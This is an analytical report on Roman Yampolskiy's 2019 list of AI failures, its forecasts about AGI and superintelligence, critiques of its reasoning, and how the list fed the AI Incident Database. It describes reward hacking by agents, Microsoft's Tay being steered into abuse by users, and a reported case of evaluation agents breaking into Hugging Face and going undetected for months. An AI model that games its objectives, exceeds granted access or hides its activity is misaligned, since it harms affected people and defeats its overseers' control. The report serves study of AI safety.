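# Yampolskiy's 2019 history of AI failures as a guide to future failures

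## The list of AI failures, from 2016 to the 2019 paper

In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy listed reported failures of artificial intelligence (AI) going back to the 1950s and predicted that later failures would be more frequent and more serious. The journal *Foresight* published the article online in November 2018 and in print in March 2019. The journal's citation uses the later year, so this report calls it "the 2019 paper". Yampolskiy works at the University of Louisville in Kentucky, where he founded the Cyber Security Lab, and much of his writing applies ideas from computer security to AI. He later wrote a book about the hazards of advanced AI, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (Routledge, 2024).

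Yampolskiy defines an AI failure as a mistake produced by the intelligence a system was built to show. This excludes ordinary software bugs and mechanical faults, however much damage they do. The mistakes can arise while a system is learning or later, when it is in use. His usual example of a learning mistake, taken from a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an image classifier that was meant to pick out tanks but learned to tell apart the backgrounds of the photographs instead.

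Most systems on the list are narrow AI, built for one task or domain. The paper's forecasts also cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would work across domains as people do, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human.

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that opened in November 2020 and incorporated part of Yampolskiy's list, records incidents rather than failures. In the AIID, an incident is an event that links a deployed AI system to real harm or near harm. An incident report is one article or document about such an event, so one incident may have many reports. Some failures are also incidents, but a Go program that loses a game has failed in Yampolskiy's sense without harming anyone, and a system that does exactly what its makers intended can still be part of an incident.

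### Earlier collections

Yampolskiy posted a shorter version of the list in 2016, and other people had been collecting AI failures for much longer. The journal's abstract nevertheless calls the 2019 paper "a first attempt to assemble a public data set of AI failures".

Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who has catalogued computer accidents since the 1980s, published *Computer-Related Risks* in 1994. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) reproduce his table of ten sources of trouble, which range from badly written requirements and wiring faults to deliberate misuse and acts of God. They found the table too broad for their purposes, because it covers hardware, and not detailed enough on software. Neumann wrote about computing in general, and his table has no separate class for AI, so his work is more a precedent for the method of cataloguing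 failures than an earlier list of AI failures.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a learned society for AI researchers, held meetings called "What Went Wrong and Why" in 2006 and 2008 so that researchers could learn from failures in their own field. Yampolskiy cites reports from both years in *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (Mind Matters, 2020), a short popular version of his 2019 paper.

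The hardest case for the claim is "Examples of AIs behaving badly", a 2015 post on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The post was public and about AI, and Yampolskiy's 2016 text cites it next to three examples of systems that satisfied a badly chosen reward: one rode a bicycle in circles around its target, one paused a game to avoid losing, and one repeatedly touched a football to get credit for possession.

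So the paper was not the first public collection of AI failures, though it may be the first dated chronology of them to mix news events with research results. "Data set" is a generous term for the list, which consists of one-line entries with references and has no separate fields for cause or severity. It also has no measure of exposure, meaning how much AI was in use at the time. In 2023 Pittaras and McGregor made a similar complaint in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* about a chronological list that, from their description, is almost certainly the 2016 version. They wrote that it held fewer than 20 incidents and included no analysis of them.

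### The sixteen entries of 2016

The 2016 timeline appears in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, by Yampolskiy and "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft. The second author is a joke about the word processor. The list is short enough to give in full.

| Year | Failure | System or event |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A program meant to solve any problem could not solve real ones | General Problem Solver |
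| 1982 | Discovery software discovered how to cheat | Eurisko |
| 1983 | A warning system reported a nuclear attack that was not happening | Soviet early-warning system |
| 2010 | Trading software set off a "flash crash" | US stock market |
| 2011 | An assistant told to "call me an ambulance" took Ambulance for the user's name | Digital assistant |
| 2013 | Neural networks saw objects in images of noise | Research systems |
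| 2015 | Automatic email replies were inappropriate | Gmail |
| 2015 | A robot for handling car parts grabbed and killed a man | Volkswagen plant |
| 2015 | Image tagging labelled black people as gorillas | Google |
| 2015 | A filter let unsuitable material through | YouTube Kids |
| 2016 | Predictions of reoffending showed racial bias | Northpointe's software |
| 2016 | Game characters made weapons outside the game's design | *Elite: Dangerous* |
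| 2016 | A patrol robot ran into a child | Knightscope robot |
| 2016 | A champion-level Go program lost a game | AlphaGo |
| 2016 | A self-driving car had a fatal crash | Tesla Autopilot |
| 2016 | A Twitter chatbot became abusive | Microsoft's Tay |

Yampolskiy does not describe a search procedure, but he thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying examples. Ten of the sixteen entries date from 2015 and 2016, roughly what one would expect if he asked people on social media in 2016 what they remembered. The references are mostly news stories and Wikipedia articles, and only the entry on noise images cites a research paper. The flash crash entry mistakenly cites a Gawker article on software that predicts reoffending, the same article cited in the reoffending entry seven places later.

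Under Yampolskiy's stated rules, the list includes only failures of intended intelligence. It counts only the first occurrence of each failure, even where the same problem came back in later years, and excludes failures due to hacking or other intentional causes.

The robot at the Volkswagen plant fits poorly with the requirement of intended intelligence. Just before the list, Yampolskiy excludes deadly accidents with industrial robots because they do not result from the machine's intelligence, yet he includes this one. When Scott and Yampolskiy revisited the death in 2019, they grouped it with other factory accidents and coded it as negligence at the design stage. AlphaGo is a questionable entry for a different reason. It won its match against Lee Sedol but lost the fourth game, so it counts as a failure only if anything short of perfect play does.

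How the rule about first occurrences applies depends on how finely one describes a failure. "Image tagging software insulted black people" and "sentencing software rated black defendants as riskier" are two failures if classified by task. If both are classified as racial bias in software, they are one failure, and only the older entry should stay. Yampolskiy never says which description to use, although the choice affects the length of the list.

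The list grew in public between its two formal versions. TechRepublic's *Top 10 AI failures of 2016* (2016) drew on it and on suggestions from other AI experts, and included all six of Yampolskiy's entries for 2016. A white paper of March 2018, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018), printed an illustrated figure of AI failures in which the heading for the YouTube Kids case matches Yampolskiy's wording exactly. Yampolskiy published a version for business readers in Harvard Business Review's *What Will Happen When Your Company's Algorithms Go Wrong?* (2017). Nine of its twelve examples come from the 2016 timeline. The other three are a medical model that misjudged asthma patients, a game-playing agent that collected its reward without finishing the game, and a beauty contest in which an AI judge marked down contestants with dark skin. The contest had already appeared in TechRepublic's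 ten, along with a comment from Yampolskiy.

### What the journal version added and dropped

By the time Yampolskiy published in *Foresight*, the list had grown from sixteen entries to "several dozen", in the words of his 2019 paper with Peter Scott. Many of the additions are older than the ones his contacts had remembered, and they partly fill the gap between 1983 and 2010. An entry for 1988 is admissions software that was biased against some applicants. In one for 1994, simulated creatures were supposed to evolve a way of walking. They grew tall and fell over instead, because the scoring rewarded movement rather than steps and a tall body covers ground as it falls. In an entry for 2005, a personal assistant program moved a meeting 50 times.

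The medical model, dated 2015, is the most instructive of the additions. It estimated the risk that a patient with pneumonia would die, and it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The data contained that pattern because hospitals treated asthmatic patients with pneumonia more intensively, so more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the treatment that improved their survival. This is the same kind of learning-phase mistake as the tank story, with the advantage that Rich Caruana and colleagues documented it in a research paper.

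These entries improve the list. They draw more on research literature and less on news coverage, and several show a system finding an unintended way to score well, which is closer to Yampolskiy's definition than a factory accident is. They also make the problem with first occurrences clearer. If biased admissions software in 1988 was the first case of its type, it is hard to see why biased software for predicting reoffending in 2016 should have its own entry.

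The 2019 journal version dropped the joke co-author, although its abstract still refers to "the authors". It also dropped the longest stretch of argument in the 2016 text, a closing case that nobody can make AGI safe. Yampolskiy argued there that nobody can program human values into a machine, because they contradict one another and change over time. He thought a fixed set of values would not help either, because nobody could verify that a system more intelligent than people, and able to modify itself, would keep them. Such a system might come to see its goodwill towards humans as a bias and remove it, as some people brought up in a religion lose their faith. He thought a ban on AGI could not work, because falling hardware costs would put the technology within reach of small teams, and he recommended settling for narrow AI, which could deliver most of the benefits. He ended with a comparison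 to theology, asking how we would control God and answering that we can't.

This argument does not draw on the sixteen failures, and the paper is better without it. A much shorter form of its conclusion remains in the journal's abstract, which still defines AI safety as letting no attack past the safety mechanisms and calls that standard unachievable.

### Tay

Tay is among the best-documented cases on the list, and it tests the rule that excludes intentional causes.

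Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote in the style of a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft's research arm had built it with the Bing team. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers gave Tay a basic grasp of language by training it on anonymised public data and material written by professional comedians. It was meant to learn the rest from the people who talked to it, until it wrote like people on the internet.

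For a few hours Tay made harmless small talk. Then someone posted a link to the account on 4chan, a message board known for trolling, and urged readers to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay had a "repeat after me" function, so anyone could dictate a tweet for it to publish. It also absorbed some of what users fed it and produced it unprompted. When one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, the bot replied that Gervais "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". Developers usually stop a chatbot from repeating certain words, such as "Hitler" and "genocide", but WGBH's *Microsoft chatbot snafu shows our robot overlords aren't ready yet* (2016) reported that Tay apparently had no such safeguard. Within 16 hours it had sent more than 95,000 tweets, many of them abusive, and Microsoft suspended the account.

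Microsoft's first statement blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". That Friday, the company published an apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Peter Lee, its head of research, wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry" for the tweets, which he called unintended (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). A week after the launch, the account came back online by mistake. It sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, according to Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, before Microsoft switched it off again. Tay's successor, Zo, ran from 2016 to 2019 and broke off conversations about politics or religion.

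Whether this was an AI failure depends on which tweets one looks at. The dictated ones were not, since the repeat function did what its designers had built it to do. The unprompted ones were: the bot was meant to learn how to converse, and it learned abuse. But the people who taught it the abuse did so on purpose. Yampolskiy's own account in Harvard Business Review has trolls who "exploited vulnerabilities in the bot's code", which is how one describes a hack. (Tay is missing from the list of twelve in that article and appears only in the advice before it.)

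Two years later Scott and Yampolskiy coded Tay as accidental, a label they reserve for failures that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. That label is hard to accept. Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online abuse, argued at the time that a bot that learns to speak on Twitter will naturally learn some abuse, and that Microsoft should have planned for it. Under Scott and Yampolskiy's scheme, this would make the failure negligent. They also have a label for malicious causes, which they apply to people tricking a Domino's Pizza app into granting points for fake pictures of pizza. They label the 2010 flash crash, which had been on the list since 2016, both accidental and malicious because they trace it partly to malicious trades.

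Keeping Tay on the list is defensible. Its users only talked to it, without breaking into anything, and a public chatbot has to cope with hostile messages. On that view, Microsoft's design caused the failure, and the trolls were just part of the conditions Tay had to handle. The view is reasonable, but it means the exclusion would rule out very little, because most attacks succeed through a weakness that a designer could have foreseen.

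That defence does not apply to The DAO, which is also on the enlarged list. The DAO was an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain through smart contracts, programs that move money automatically when set conditions hold. In June 2016 someone drained about $60 million from it. Forbes' *Ethereum's DAO Hacking Shows That Coders Are Not Infallible* (2016) described this as the deliberate act of someone who had spotted a loophole. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares the loophole to a cash machine that checks the balance, pays out, and only then deducts the amount. The attacker kept withdrawing before the deduction was made. A computer scientist had warned of this weakness in 2014, and a group of researchers began drafting a call for a moratorium on the fund three weeks before the attack.

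The theft was intentional, and the contract had no intelligence that could have made a mistake. It carried out fixed instructions in an unsafe order. Yampolskiy mentions a definition, which he calls extreme, under which any program containing an "if statement" is narrow AI and every bug in it is an AI failure. That definition would cover the contract, but his rule excluding hacking would still keep The DAO off the list.

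## How the paper reasons from past failures to future ones

### Diagnosing the failures

Yampolskiy separates mistakes a system makes while learning, like the tank classifier's, from mistakes it makes in use. In the 2016 text, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker say almost nothing about what causes mistakes in use. They write that a system "may succumb to a number of possible causes" and refer readers to other papers.

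The 2019 paper lists several causes of failure. Some developers train a system on data that do not represent the people or situations it will meet, some never test it under rare conditions, and some let users control the data it learns from. The paper's cases illustrate these causes. In 1983, the Soviet warning system reported sunlight reflected off clouds as missiles, a rare alignment that its designers had not allowed for. Tay's users wrote much of the material that it learned from. But Tay also shows a weakness in sorting failures into those that occur during learning and those that occur during use, because it kept learning while in use and its mistakes belong to both phases.

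Yampolskiy classifies bias using a scheme that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published in 1996. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who commission and build a system. Technical bias comes from the limits of the hardware or the method. Emergent bias appears after release, when people use the system in a setting its designers did not foresee. The scheme is useful because each kind needs a different fix. For example, the admissions software of 1988 copied the preferences of earlier human selectors, so debugging the code would not have made it fair.

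The 2019 paper also compares AI failures with the mishaps of children, drawing partly on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda that describes several kinds of accident. A negative side effect can occur when a designer specifies a task but leaves out the rest of the environment, so the objective does not penalize damage there. Yampolskiy compares this to a child making a mess. Reward hacking occurs when an easy trick satisfies the objective as written but defeats its purpose, which he compares to a child finding the candy jar.

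The comparison with children is only an aid to explanation. The agenda contains a better argument for Yampolskiy's forecast than his list does. According to the agenda, side effects are much more likely in complex environments, and an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. If so, we have a definite reason to expect more capable systems to cause worse accidents.

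Mistakes of this kind still happen. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which agents satisfied the task as defined but not as the researchers intended. It reports that most experienced developers now expect most reward functions to have exploitable loopholes, and it advises against trusting a new objective even after extensive experiments. The cases are anecdotes, so they are weak evidence of how common such mistakes are.

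### The rule and the eight predictions

From his list Yampolskiy draws one generalisation: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." He admits that it may seem trivial but calls it a powerful tool for predicting the failures of narrow AI. In 2016 he used it to make eight predictions:

- Software that writes jokes will sometimes be unfunny.
- Sex robots will fail to give an orgasm or to stop at the right time.
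- Sarcasm detectors will mix up sarcastic and sincere remarks.
- Software that describes videos will get film plots wrong.
- Virtual worlds generated by software may not be compelling.
- AI doctors will make some misdiagnoses that a human doctor would not.
- Hiring software will have a systematic bias and will therefore pick poor performers.
- A robot explorer on Mars will misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater.

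The Mind Matters version of 2020 repeats seven of these and leaves out the sex robots.

Most of the predictions just replace X with a task. The prediction that virtual worlds "may not" be compelling is worded so weakly that it could hardly turn out false. The predictions about doctors, hiring and Mars go beyond the rule. The rule implies that an AI doctor will get some diagnoses wrong, but not that a human would avoid those errors, that hiring software will fail through bias, or that a Mars robot will end up in a crater. Yampolskiy must have got those details from what he knows about how such systems fail, and they make the predictions worth checking.

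The rule predicts only that a system will fail eventually, so it can hold even for a system that rarely fails. Suppose a system has a 0.001 chance of failing each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of getting through n uses without a failure is 0.999 to the power n. For 1,000 uses that is about 0.37, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. For 10,000 uses it is over 99.99%. Any constant chance above zero makes a failure almost certain if people use the system often enough. People use popular software millions of times a day, so the rule is a good guide for systems like that.

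But neither assumption is safe. Independence doesn't hold if, for example, one program in a thousand has a flaw that shows up on first use and the rest have no flaws. The chance that a given program has failed is then 0.001 after one use and still 0.001 after a million.

The chance of failure also need not stay constant, because engineers repair things. Suppose the chance of failing on trial n is 1/(n+1)², which gives 1/4 on the first trial, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third. The chance of surviving the first N trials is

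(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(N+1)²) = (N+2) / (2(N+1)).

The product simplifies because each factor 1 − 1/k² equals (k−1)(k+1)/k², and most terms in neighbouring factors cancel. The chance of survival is about 0.545 after ten trials and about 0.5005 after 1,000. It never drops below one half, so a system that begins with a one in four chance of failing has an even chance of never failing.

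Repairs have to come quickly enough for this to happen. If the chance of failure on trial n is 1/(n+1), it also shrinks towards zero, but the chance of surviving the first N trials is 1/(N+1), so eventual failure is again certain. In general, if the trials are independent and no single trial is sure to fail, a system has some chance of never failing if and only if its chances of failure add up to a finite total. Whether an AI will eventually fail therefore depends partly on how fast people improve it, which can't be determined from a list of past failures.

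Even where the rule holds, it doesn't specify how often a system will fail, when, or how badly. It is consistent with one failure in a thousand uses or one in a billion, and with failures as minor as a bad joke or as serious as a plane crash. No record of success could refute it, because the system might still fail later.

### The "exponential trend"

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also write that the 2016 timeline "has an exponential trend". This claim is about frequency, so it could supply some of what the rule lacks. The Mind Matters version makes the same claim about a list of twenty entries. The dates in the two lists are as follows.

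| Years | Entries in the 2016 timeline | Entries in the 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–1983 | 3 | 4 |
| 1984–2009 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010–2014 | 3 | 3 |
| 2015 | 4 | 5 |
| 2016 | 6 | 8 |
| 2017–2019 | not yet reached | 0 |

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. The entries don't follow that pattern, because there are three, then none for 26 years, then a burst in two years. A chart of them would still rise steeply at the end.

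Mind Matters suggests that the gap in the list of failures reflects the "AI Winter", a name for periods when interest in AI and funding for it collapsed. The gap is too long for that to be the whole explanation. The journal version includes failures from 1988, 1994 and 2005, so part of the gap existed only because nobody had looked for failures in those years.

The bottom row of the table is the most damaging. The Mind Matters article came out in 2020, but its newest failure dates from 2016. Yampolskiy probably kept most of his old list and added a few older cases. If the list were a measurement of AI failures, it would mean that AI stopped failing in new ways once he first published it.

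At least four things besides a real increase could explain why the examples cluster in 2015 and 2016. For example, the social media contacts who supplied them probably remembered recent events best, and journalists were paying much more attention to AI by then. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a piece published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, warn that the AI Incident Database is also weakened by its reliance on the press, because its incidents come through the "selective and biased process" by which events become news.

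Yampolskiy also has no figures for how much AI was used, so he cannot work out how the rate of failure changed. If a technology fails ten times in a million uses one year and twenty times in ten million uses the next, the count of failures doubles while the rate falls to a fifth of what it was. A reader needs the count to estimate how much harm to expect, and the rate to judge whether the technology is becoming more reliable. Yampolskiy's count covers only the failures he learned of.

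The rule of listing only first occurrences creates a different distortion. It leaves out repeats, which hides growth in familiar failures. If people kept using AI for the same few tasks, new entries should eventually stop. A rise in first occurrences would then be a sign that people were using AI for new tasks, which they were. That is evidence of how widely people were using AI, but it does not show that any particular system was getting worse.

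The number of AI failures probably grew in the decade before 2016 because people were using far more AI. The paper's list is weak evidence of that growth, and even weaker evidence that failures will increase "proportionate to AIs' capability", since it contains no measure of capability. The list also shows no clear trend in severity, since the entry with the highest stakes is the false nuclear alarm of 1983 and one of the latest is a lost game of Go.

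### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Yampolskiy extends these cases to AGI by treating AGI as a superset of all narrow AIs. He infers that AGI will have a superset of their failures, including failures that arise when individual failures combine and new "superfailures" that might threaten humanity's existence.

A system that can do everything a narrow AI can do will not necessarily fail in the same ways, because it may know more and do the same tasks better. The assistant that took Ambulance for its user's name failed because it lacked ordinary understanding, and a general system would be less likely to make that mistake. The paper's reasoning does still support the claim that a system that acts in many domains can do damage in many of them.

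Since no AGI had failed, the 2019 paper illustrates superfailures with a borrowed list of imagined accidents. In one, a housekeeping robot cooks the family pet for dinner. In another, an AGI that makes paperclips never stops and turns the universe into raw material. These are thought experiments rather than extrapolations from the record, although several resemble reward hacking on a larger scale. Their likelihood depends on how such systems would work and what people would let them do.

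Yampolskiy then takes a more general principle from computer security. He called it the "Fundamental Theorem of Security" in 2016 and a "Thesis" when he quoted it in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). "Thesis" is more accurate, as he had not proved it. The principle is that every security system will eventually fail, and that anyone whose system has not yet failed should "just wait longer". His evidence is a long list of picked locks, prison escapes, bribed police officers and forged money.

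The catalogue shows that every kind of protection has failed somewhere, but not that every lock gets picked. Many locks are scrapped without ever being picked. The arithmetic above applies here too, since a lock with a constant risk of failure would eventually fail if it stayed in use forever, but no lock does.

Yampolskiy thinks AI safety and cybersecurity have different goals. Cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks. A breach is usually tolerable and often partial, and the defenders can try again. He considers failures of narrow AI to be of the same moderate severity. But he thinks a superintelligence is either under control or not, and that a single failure could destroy everything, so no failure is acceptable. That standard can't be met if every security system eventually fails.

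Yampolskiy compares making AGI safe to making a human safe, which he calls the Safe Human Problem. An AGI and a human are both agents of at least human intelligence, and he says that AGI safety "could be reduced to" the human problem. People have tried for thousands of years to make humans safe with laws, religion, punishment and love, but humans still lie, steal and kill. Yampolskiy takes this failure as a bad sign for AGI.

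Reducing AGI safety to human safety would not show that AGI safety is hard because human safety is hard. In computer science, reducing problem A to problem B means that a solution to B would give a solution to A, so this reduction would mean that a method for making humans safe would also make AGI safe. To show that AGI safety is at least as hard as human safety, Yampolskiy would have to show that a method for making AGI safe would also work on people. It might not, because developers can copy an AI, reset it, inspect its internals and run it a thousand times on the same problem. He leaves the formal argument outside the scope of the paper.

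Yampolskiy gives a better version of the argument in a 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification. He says people have never made a safe human, but humans have roughly equal power, so a group can restrain any one of them. That would not work with something far more intelligent than everyone else. This version does not depend on the reduction, only on the premise that it would be far more powerful than people.

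### One chance

Yampolskiy introduces his examples of AI failures with the old warning that people who cannot learn from history will repeat it. Later, he writes that with AGI "learning from failure is not an option", because there will be only one chance to succeed and only one test run will be possible.

The two statements are compatible if history serves only to support a forecast. A record of failures might persuade people that AGI will fail too, even if it does not show them how to prevent that. But people survived every failure on the list and could study it, and Yampolskiy argues that superintelligence would be different in exactly this respect. The list can therefore make failure seem likely, but it cannot support the claim that one failure would be final.

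In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy says that the victim of a hacked account can get a new password and credit card and move on, but nobody gets a second try after an existential disaster. He describes the task as building the most complex software ever, with no bugs on the first attempt, and keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more. Fridman objects that AI improves in increments on the way to AGI, which is a good objection because each increment is a chance to learn.

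The odds of avoiding disaster depend heavily on how much that learning reduces the risk. With a constant 1% chance of disaster each year, the chance of getting through a century is about 37%. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of getting through a century is about 98%, and it stays at about 98% over any longer period. The one-chance argument therefore needs a reason why experience with weaker systems will not reduce the risk quickly enough.

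In *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that any warning will come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, and that people learn from an accident only if they can work out what went wrong. NASA's engineers understood Apollo 1 well enough to trace the probable causes of the 1967 fire that killed its crew, including worn wiring near a leaky coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later Apollo craft sent to land on the moon landed there. When an AI misbehaves, by contrast, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause.

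This argument is stronger than Yampolskiy's because it is specific about what is missing. It is also less final, since better tools for inspecting AI would weaken it. Yampolskiy's own list includes a small-scale counterexample. Caruana and his colleagues could explain why their pneumonia model misjudged asthma patients because they had deliberately built models that people could read, which is much harder to do with a large neural network.

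### The case for ordinary safety methods

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers and the organisations that use AI can manage accidents much as other industries do, without a perfect defence. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops a system when it crosses a set threshold. Engineers can also duplicate critical components, make actions reversible, and give a system access only to what its task requires. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, the flash crash of 2010, is also on Yampolskiy's list. People learned from that failure and introduced new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers.

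Narayanan and Kapoor also think people would notice a dangerously literal system early. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, which ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of something important. They also deny that anyone can put a meaningful probability on AI catastrophe, because an estimate needs either similar past events or a precise model, and they find neither. This argument counts against using Yampolskiy's list to forecast how a superintelligence would behave, but not against his forecasts about narrow AI.

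Yampolskiy can accept much of this. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which he wrote with Robert Williams, applies two established theories of industrial accidents to AI. According to normal accident theory, complex systems with tightly linked parts will sometimes fail whatever their operators do. High reliability theory concerns organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents. Yampolskiy would have had no reason to write such a practical guide if he thought ordinary methods were useless for present systems.

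Yampolskiy disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what happens when a system can work against its safeguards. If three safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, and fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. But if one cause can defeat all three, the combined risk may be close to one in a hundred. Yampolskiy regards AI safety as partly adversarial, like cryptography, and a capable adversary looks for such common weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders have advantages too, including being able to examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception. They also consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent, so part of the dispute is over whether Yampolskiy's adversary could exist.

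In the Great Simplification interview, Yampolskiy compares a safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion device. He says its makers would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never made a mistake, however capable the AI became and whoever attacked it. The comparison is of limited help because physics rules out perpetual motion, while no comparable law implies that a single AI mistake must be fatal, a claim his critics dispute.

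Yampolskiy's remark about testing answers Narayanan and Kapoor more directly. He says developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but a sufficiently capable system is already dangerous during the test, and by then "it may be too late". If he is right, the early trials that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on are themselves dangerous. He cites a July 2026 case in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and says the agents' activity had gone undetected for months. This supports his point about tests, but people eventually discovered the activity and were able to investigate it.

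## How the list became part of the AI Incident Database

### A code for each failure

In July 2019 Yampolskiy and Peter Scott proposed a way to record more about each failure than fits in a one-line entry. They label a failure with codes for its consequences, the human intent behind it, how hard it was to prevent, and the stage of the product's life at which the fault arose. Tay's label, for example, is "CYS, AA, PS, LC/LD". Scott and Yampolskiy hoped the codes would help people choose a response after a failure and help developers assess risks beforehand.

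| Dimension | Possible values | Tay's code |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural; for individuals, corporations or communities | CYS: social, for a community |
| Agency | Accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious | AA: accidental |
| Preventability | Trivial, some difficulty, great difficulty or unpreventable | PS: preventable with some difficulty |
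| Stage | Concept, design, development, testing, operation or decommissioning | LC/LD: concept or design |

Scott and Yampolskiy added "concept" and "decommissioning" to the usual stages of software development. A concept fault means the product itself may have been a bad idea. Under Tay's label, the fault lies in the idea or design of the bot rather than in how Microsoft ran it. A review before launch could catch such a fault, which is another reason to doubt that Tay's failure was accidental.

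They admit that the codes for agency and preventability are partly subjective. For example, they code Google's "gorilla" labels as negligent but the biased software for predicting reoffending as accidental, although they blame a lack of diversity in the data for much of the bias in both kinds of system.

They also stretch the word "failure" to cover software that does exactly what its makers intended. For example, they count Chinese software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre as a failure because many Western observers would consider its effects harmful. Yampolskiy's earlier definition would exclude it. Like them, the AIID chose harm as its test.

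The codes were not added to the AI Incident Database. Its *About* page lists Nikiforos Pittaras and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, as the taxonomy editors.

### How Sam Yoon built the first dataset

The cases had more influence than the codes. According to the AI Incident Database's *Database Roadmap*, its first dataset dates from 2019 and combines lists from Yampolskiy, Catherine Olsson and Sam Yoon. Olsson had worked at Google Brain, an AI research group. Yoon was a contractor for the Partnership on AI, which launched the database. Technology companies fund the Partnership, and its board is split between corporate partners and non-profit groups.

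The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how Yoon collected incidents. Yampolskiy and Olsson supplied a set of links. Yoon ran a series of Google searches using keywords from them and opened the promising results on the first three pages. If a result had good information about the event, Yoon added it, along with any other relevant cases found during the search. Yoon left out results that were hypothetical or academic, or that involved no real harm. The first dataset contained more than 1,000 incident reports.

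Yampolskiy's links therefore helped determine what Yoon searched for, as well as adding his own cases. This probably carried some of the list's gaps into the database, because a search that starts from failures two people have already noticed will mostly find more coverage of those failures and others like them. Google's top results also favour events that many outlets covered, and the collection relied on sources in English. The AIID's maintainers warn that it represents "public incidents" rather than all incidents known within the industry.

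### What the database owes to Yampolskiy

Yampolskiy contributed cases to the AI Incident Database but did not design it. Sean McGregor, the machine-learning researcher who started the database, introduced it in a November 2020 paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*. In the paper, he thanks Yampolskiy and four others by name for collecting many of the incidents. The database credits each incident to whoever first submitted a report about it, and McGregor cites Incident 1, on YouTube Kids, under Yampolskiy's name.

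That version's reference list omits the 2019 paper. McGregor discusses earlier lists of AI failures by Olsson, Patrick Hall and Charlie Pownall, but not Yampolskiy's. The conference version (McGregor 2021), which has the same title, does cite the 2019 paper, along with Scott and Yampolskiy's classification. It cites both as examples of work by researchers who study individual cases, not as sources of data or design.

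In *When AI Systems Fail*, its announcement of the launch, the Partnership on AI thanks a longer list of contributors that also includes four people from CSET. Yampolskiy and Robert Williams later cited the database in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* as a joint work with Yampolskiy among its authors. The AIID calls him a "contributor", which is more accurate.

McGregor modeled the AI Incident Database on two older databases. US aviation authorities keep searchable records of accidents and incidents, including details such as the weather, the aircraft and the phase of flight. McGregor partly credits this self-examination for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The other model was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public register of software security flaws that then held 141,076 entries. Each flaw has a number, so engineers at different companies can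 be sure they are discussing the same one.

The comparison with aviation has limits, in part because US law requires the aviation industry to report its accidents, and no such requirement existed for AI when the AIID began. The 81-fold figure also depends on a count of passenger miles. McGregor's design has no equivalent measure of exposure, which is also the most serious gap in Yampolskiy's list.

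### Which of his cases became incidents

Several of Yampolskiy's cases are in the database, and others fall outside its definition because they harmed nobody and did not come close.

| Case on Yampolskiy's list | Place in the AIID |
|---|---|
| Unsuitable videos on YouTube Kids, 2015 | Incident 1, with 14 reports |
| Unauthorised weapons in *Elite: Dangerous*, 2016 | Incident 38, with 11 reports |
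| Matching of US medical graduates to hospital posts, 1984 | Incident 42 |
| Beauty contest judged by AI, 2016 | Incident 49 |
| Tay, 2016 | Included, with 28 reports |
| Stock market flash crash, 2010 | Included |
| Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, playing loud music, 2017 | Included, with 4 reports |
| General Problem Solver, 1959 | Outside the definition |
| Simulated creatures that grew tall and fell over, 1994 | Outside the definition |
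| AlphaGo's lost game, 2016 | Outside the definition |

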